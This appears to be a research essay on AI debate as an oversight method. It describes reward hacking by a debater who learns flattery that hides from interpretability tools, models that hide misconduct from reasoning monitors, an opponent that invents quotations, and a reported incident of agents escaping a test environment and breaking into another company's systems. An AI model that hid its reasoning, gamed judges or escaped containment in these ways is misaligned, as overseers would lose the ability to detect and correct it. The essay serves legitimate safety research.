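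The main example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If one requirement fails, checking one at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A person who does 90% of the checks correctly would have to see more than 300 checks pass before accepting the schedule.

Long reviews also put true claims at risk, because every check is another chance for a mistake. Even if the person did 99.9% of checks correctly and the model always answered properly, a correct schedule would be guaranteed only about a 74% chance of being accepted. Reviews can be much shorter when each check is more likely to expose a false claim. If that chance is 50% for every check and the person makes no mistakes, five checks are enough.

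This shows why it helps to have an opponent choose what to check. In a record of a trillion steps with one error, about three trillion random checks would have to pass to reach the 5% limit. With bisection, Alice leads the judge to the faulty step in about 40 rounds.

Finding q is much harder for a claim about meaning, because nobody knows how often a wrong interpretation would fail a randomly chosen test. Alice can help by proposing a specific alternative. If she says the probe measures message length, the judge can choose cases so that length and flattery predict opposite results in half of them. A probe that measured only length would fail about half of these tests, so five might be enough to expose it. This works only for alternatives that somebody thinks of, and Zhang and colleagues say their protocol does not elicit latent knowledge.

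They haven't tested it on people, either. They reported experiments in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, then accepted or rejected each answer. The verifying models didn't follow the protocol, but their error rates give some idea of what an unaided model can do. The last column applies those rates to the example above, in which 5% of allegations are true.

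| Model answering and model checking | Questions | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Accepted allegations that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 4% |

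The verifiers were tested on science questions rather than allegations about motives, and the GPQA figures for false answers rest on fewer than 50 cases per pair. Still, none of these verifiers would be good enough to judge Bob's allegations. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, so its approval gave no reason to think an answer was true.

### Can a second debate settle what a pointer means?

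If the judge can't tell what Alice's activation means, the debaters could hold a second debate about it. CeSIA's *Debate*, a teaching text from a French AI safety centre, reports Bowman's suggestion that debate could clarify whether an interpretability hypothesis is correct. But it also says interpretability is still needed to check whether a debater's explanation matches its internal process. The two methods could then rely on each other, unless the second debate leads to something the judge can check without trusting either method.

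A human can sometimes check a debater's interpretation of an activation with an experiment. Suppose Bob says the activation represents a wish to please the rater. Alice says it represents a belief that the rater knows the local builders well, which would make the rater's preference a reason to think A is good. They can settle this by changing the messages so that the rater prefers A but admits to knowing nothing about builders. Bob's interpretation predicts that Alice will still favour A, while her own predicts that she won't. The judge only has to agree that the test is fair and count the recommendations.

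The debate could also end with a survey. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for uncertain judgements, one debater estimates how many people would agree with a statement, and if the other objects, the judge asks a sample of them. In their example, a debater who leaves a study out of a review estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. Bob could likewise claim that 75% of readers would call a line in Alice's chain of thought flattering. Asking about 100 readers would measure this to within about nine percentage points. But for its formal guarantee, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers on the disputed point, even when an error in the judgements changes the final result by no more than its own size.

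A survey would show only how the line looks to people, which is also what a human simulator reports. It wouldn't show what the line meant to Alice. The guarantee also requires reasoning that people could in principle check, and nobody knows how to write out such reasoning for a set of activations.

Disputes are hardest to settle when both interpretations predict the same result in every test the judge can run. For example, Bob might say that Alice is honest only when someone can check her answers, while Alice says she is always honest. The two claims differ only about answers that nobody can check, so the judge can't run an experiment to decide between them.

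## Do the thoughts stay readable when debaters are trained to win?

Bob can only point to evidence that is still in Alice's internal reasoning. Once judges rule against her because of what he finds there, training will change her reasoning as well as her arguments. That could make her more honest or just make her reasoning harder to read.

### Two ways to stop losing

In the contractor example, Alice notes that the rater prefers A, chooses A for that reason and praises A's work. Bob points to the note, the judge is convinced that it affected her choice, and Alice loses. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it does less of what it did in lost debates and more of what it did in won ones. Alice could avoid the same loss by choosing the builder on merit. She could also keep following the rater's preference but leave no trace that Bob's tools can read. The reward depends only on the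 verdict, so it doesn't distinguish between these two changes.

Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. An honest recommendation wins 50% of debates. A flattering one wins 60% if Bob fails to expose it and 10% if he succeeds. If e is the chance that he exposes it, a flattering Alice wins

60% − 50% × e.

| Alice's habit | Chance that Bob exposes it | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends on merit | – | 50% |
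| Flatters and writes down why | 60% | 30% |
| Flatters and leaves little trace | 5% | 57.5% |

Flattery no longer helps a debater once the chance of exposure passes 20%. Bob's access to the debater's reasoning therefore makes open flattery a losing strategy, but flattery that leaves little trace still works better than honesty.

Training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. If Alice sometimes recommends on merit and almost never flatters without leaving a trace in her reasoning, she may learn to be honest before she tries hidden flattery often enough for training to reinforce it. Longer training gives her more chances to try it. Bob is learning too and may get better at exposing her, but only as far as his tools allow. Alice also gives up less by hiding her reasoning when it is easy enough to do without writing it down.

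Mistaken verdicts also discourage debaters from reasoning openly. An honest Alice might note the rater's preference in her chain of thought, ignore it, and still lose because the judge misreads the note. Training would then teach her to stop writing such notes. Her recommendations would be as good as before, but readers would learn less from her chain of thought.

Researchers have seen models trained against a monitor of their reasoning keep the misconduct and drop the visible sign of it.

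### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, by Shah and colleagues, urges caution about using a monitor as a training signal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the people and programs that monitor that reasoning. The guidelines do recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, so graders can still punish a model for its actions without judging its reasoning.

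Hubinger's proposal conflicts with this rule because it rewards debaters based on the verdict of a judge who sees internal evidence. The rule as reported covers only automated graders and written reasoning, so a human judge who looked at activations would not break it, but Alice would have the same incentive to hide her reasoning. Even if only Bob could read her chain of thought, she would lose more often after writing the incriminating line, because he would know what to ask.

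Hubinger wanted to check models during training because a model that had already become deceptive might fool later checks. OpenAI's rule protects the evidence that those later checks need. If developers follow Hubinger and the model learns to hide its deception, they have a dishonest model and have also damaged their means of detecting this. A model trained under OpenAI's rule may still become deceptive, but developers keep a chance of reading its reasoning. With current tools, that seems a good reason to keep written reasoning out of the reward.

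However, the rule doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Models that are better at predicting text also tend to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

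Developers therefore have to keep measuring how readable a model's chain of thought is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring this during training and again before release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Developers training debaters could take the same measurements and stop training if the chains of thought became less informative.

### What an opponent can do without reading thoughts

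*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind experiment with mathematics problems, followed the same principle. The model reasoned before each turn, and neither the judge nor the other player saw that reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how much an opponent can help a judge during training when both see only the model's claims.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. Alice solved a competition-style problem and Bob criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison where a program rewarded Alice for matching them.

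| What determined Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who read only her solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also read Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| A program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob's criticism closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program. The two-point gain was small, but it lasted. When Alice trained without an opponent, her accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions included remarks written as if by the judge or Bob. When Bob took part, her accuracy levelled off and stayed there. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

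Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In one version, he was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. But he got a higher reward when the judge ruled against Alice, and he attacked her just as he did when told to make the strongest case he could. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

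Telling a Bob with internal access to report only genuine findings would therefore probably not be enough if false ones also won debates.

The researchers also had to limit Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. They acknowledge that the limit may stop him from explaining subtle errors. It could be a bigger handicap if he had to explain what an activation meant and how he had tested it.

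The researchers compare Bob to a defence attorney and accept that he may lie. They plan to use only Alice's first answer after training, so they mostly don't mind what he does as long as her answers improve. With access to internal reasoning, his lies could do more lasting damage, because each successful false allegation would teach Alice to reveal less.

The researchers also tested Alice with a prompt telling her to give wrong answers. During training, she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than an aim the model has learned. Their accuracy scores also cover only final answers, so a correct answer could still come from bad reasoning.

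### Does training find the honest strategy?

Lechner and colleagues give a small example in which two opposed debaters, Alice and Bob, get stuck on a wrong answer. They debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments, and Bob replies "yes" or "no". If she uses the sound argument, the judge reaches the true answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the unsound one, the judge adopts Bob's reply. Alice doesn't know which argument is sound, so she picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them as long as she wins, and tries another combination when she loses.

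A quarter of the time, she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If Bob contradicts her, she loses and tries something else. If he repeats her answer, she wins and never has a reason to change. So if Bob always repeats her answer, there will be at least 250 wrong answers on average over 1,000 rounds.

Bob gains nothing by agreeing with Alice, but the common method of comparing strategies by how many rounds he could lose in the worst case doesn't rule it out. In the worst case, Alice gives the true answer with the sound argument every time, so Bob loses every round whatever he does, and all his strategies rank equally. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses he could have avoided, which they call his regret. If Bob minimises regret, he always contradicts Alice in this example, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

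Minimising regret doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, opposed debaters who minimise regret can still get half of the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training in which the debaters cooperate and Bob raises objections only to help the judge reach the truth.

These examples are artificial and don't show how often real training would fail, but the first closely resembles the contractor case. If Bob never challenges Alice's hidden flattery, she keeps winning and training gives her no reason to stop. Cooperation is also risky if the developers don't already trust the model. The DeepMind researchers warn that two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge, and that debate gives an accurate signal only if both try as hard as they can to win.

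### Reading a frozen copy

The best evidence that training on a model's internal signals need not make them unreliable comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used activations to make Google's Gemma 3 12B hallucinate less, meaning that it presented fewer false statements as fact.

They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the factual claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's findings from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. The reward included these scores and checks that the text was readable and on topic.

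The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text written by the model in training. Training couldn't change how the frozen copy represented a given text, so the model could raise its score only by writing something different. The researchers wanted good corrections to be easier to learn than text that fooled the probes.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The other 48 came from finding and fixing false claims as it wrote, so most of the benefit depended on the probes still running after training.

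The researchers had thought the reward probes might work less well on the trained model's own activations. To test this, they used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The success rate was essentially the same whether they ran the probes on the trained model or the frozen copy. This is encouraging, because it means the trained model's activations remained readable with the same probes that had supplied its reward.

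However, the comparison comes from a single run of one fairly small model, after 360 steps of training. Prasad and colleagues say that with more training, the model might learn to evade the probes. The model could also earn the reward honestly with little difficulty, by withdrawing claims it was unsure about. A debater that wins by flattery might win less often if it became honest.

In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz reports that his guests, Goodfire's own Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, consider such methods immature and probably unsuitable for today's frontier models. McGrath's main principle is to avoid fighting backpropagation, the procedure that works out how training should change each weight. If a reward favours some behaviour, training will tend to produce it despite any attempt to block it. Developers should therefore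 arrange the training so that the behaviour they want is also the easiest to learn. For debate, honest recommendations would need to win more often than any kind of flattery the model could readily learn.

A frozen copy may also be the wrong model for Bob to read, because its activations show how the original model represents Alice's text, not what Alice was computing when she wrote it. If she recommended A to please the rater, and an honest model would have written the same recommendation, the frozen copy would give the same result for both. Hallucinations are easier to detect this way because the false claim is in the text. Developers could use a frozen copy to compute the reward and inspect Alice's own activations separately, if the tools still worked on her.

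### Saving the evidence for an audit

Developers could instead keep internal evidence out of the reward by training Alice and Bob in claims-only debates and giving Bob access to Alice's reasoning only during audits of the finished model. Bob could learn to use the tools beforehand on separate models with planted faults. The DeepMind researchers make a similar suggestion for ordinary debate: train the models first, then occasionally run full debates after release to catch undesirable behaviour.

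Internal evidence can also help during training without affecting the reward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that begins with probes on a model's activations. Other models then review the model's reasoning and actions, and people investigate if necessary. OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

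Outside assessors are also starting to do this kind of work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards.

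Repeated audits can also favour models whose thoughts the auditors can't read, though this pressure is much weaker than a reward at every step of training. Suppose that 95% of training runs produce a flatterer, and that an audit passes 10% of flatterers and 95% of honest models. If the developers keep starting again until a model passes, they will get a flatterer about two times out of three. Developers would do better to find out why a model failed and change the training before trying again.

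Developers could also use some tools in the reward and hold others back. Say that a probe and a decoder each flag 40% of Alice's recommendations before training, and only the probe affects her reward. If the probe later flags 5% and the decoder still flags 35%, Alice has probably learned to avoid the probe. If both flag 5%, she may have stopped flattering, or she may have become harder for both tools to read. To investigate, developers could remove the rater's preference from the messages and check whether her recommendations change.

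That test could also decide the debates. Bob would read Alice's reasoning to work out which fact might have influenced her, but the judge would rule only on whether removing that fact changed her recommendation. Alice couldn't pass just by leaving fewer traces of the fact in her reasoning. She would still have some incentive to hide its influence, since that would make it harder for Bob to choose the right fact, but the incentive should be weaker than if the judge ruled on her thoughts directly.

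Developers might also be able to restore a chain of thought that training has made less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is uncertainty. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the chain of thought. If Alice recommends A and B equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about her choice. If her reasoning always reveals which she will choose, none remains, so the mutual information is one bit.

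This reward requires no monitor or examples labelled as good or bad. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. But a reader can sometimes predict an answer from a chain of thought that doesn't give the real reason for it. If Alice always writes that A does better work just before recommending A, a reader can predict every recommendation and still not learn that she was following the rater's preference.
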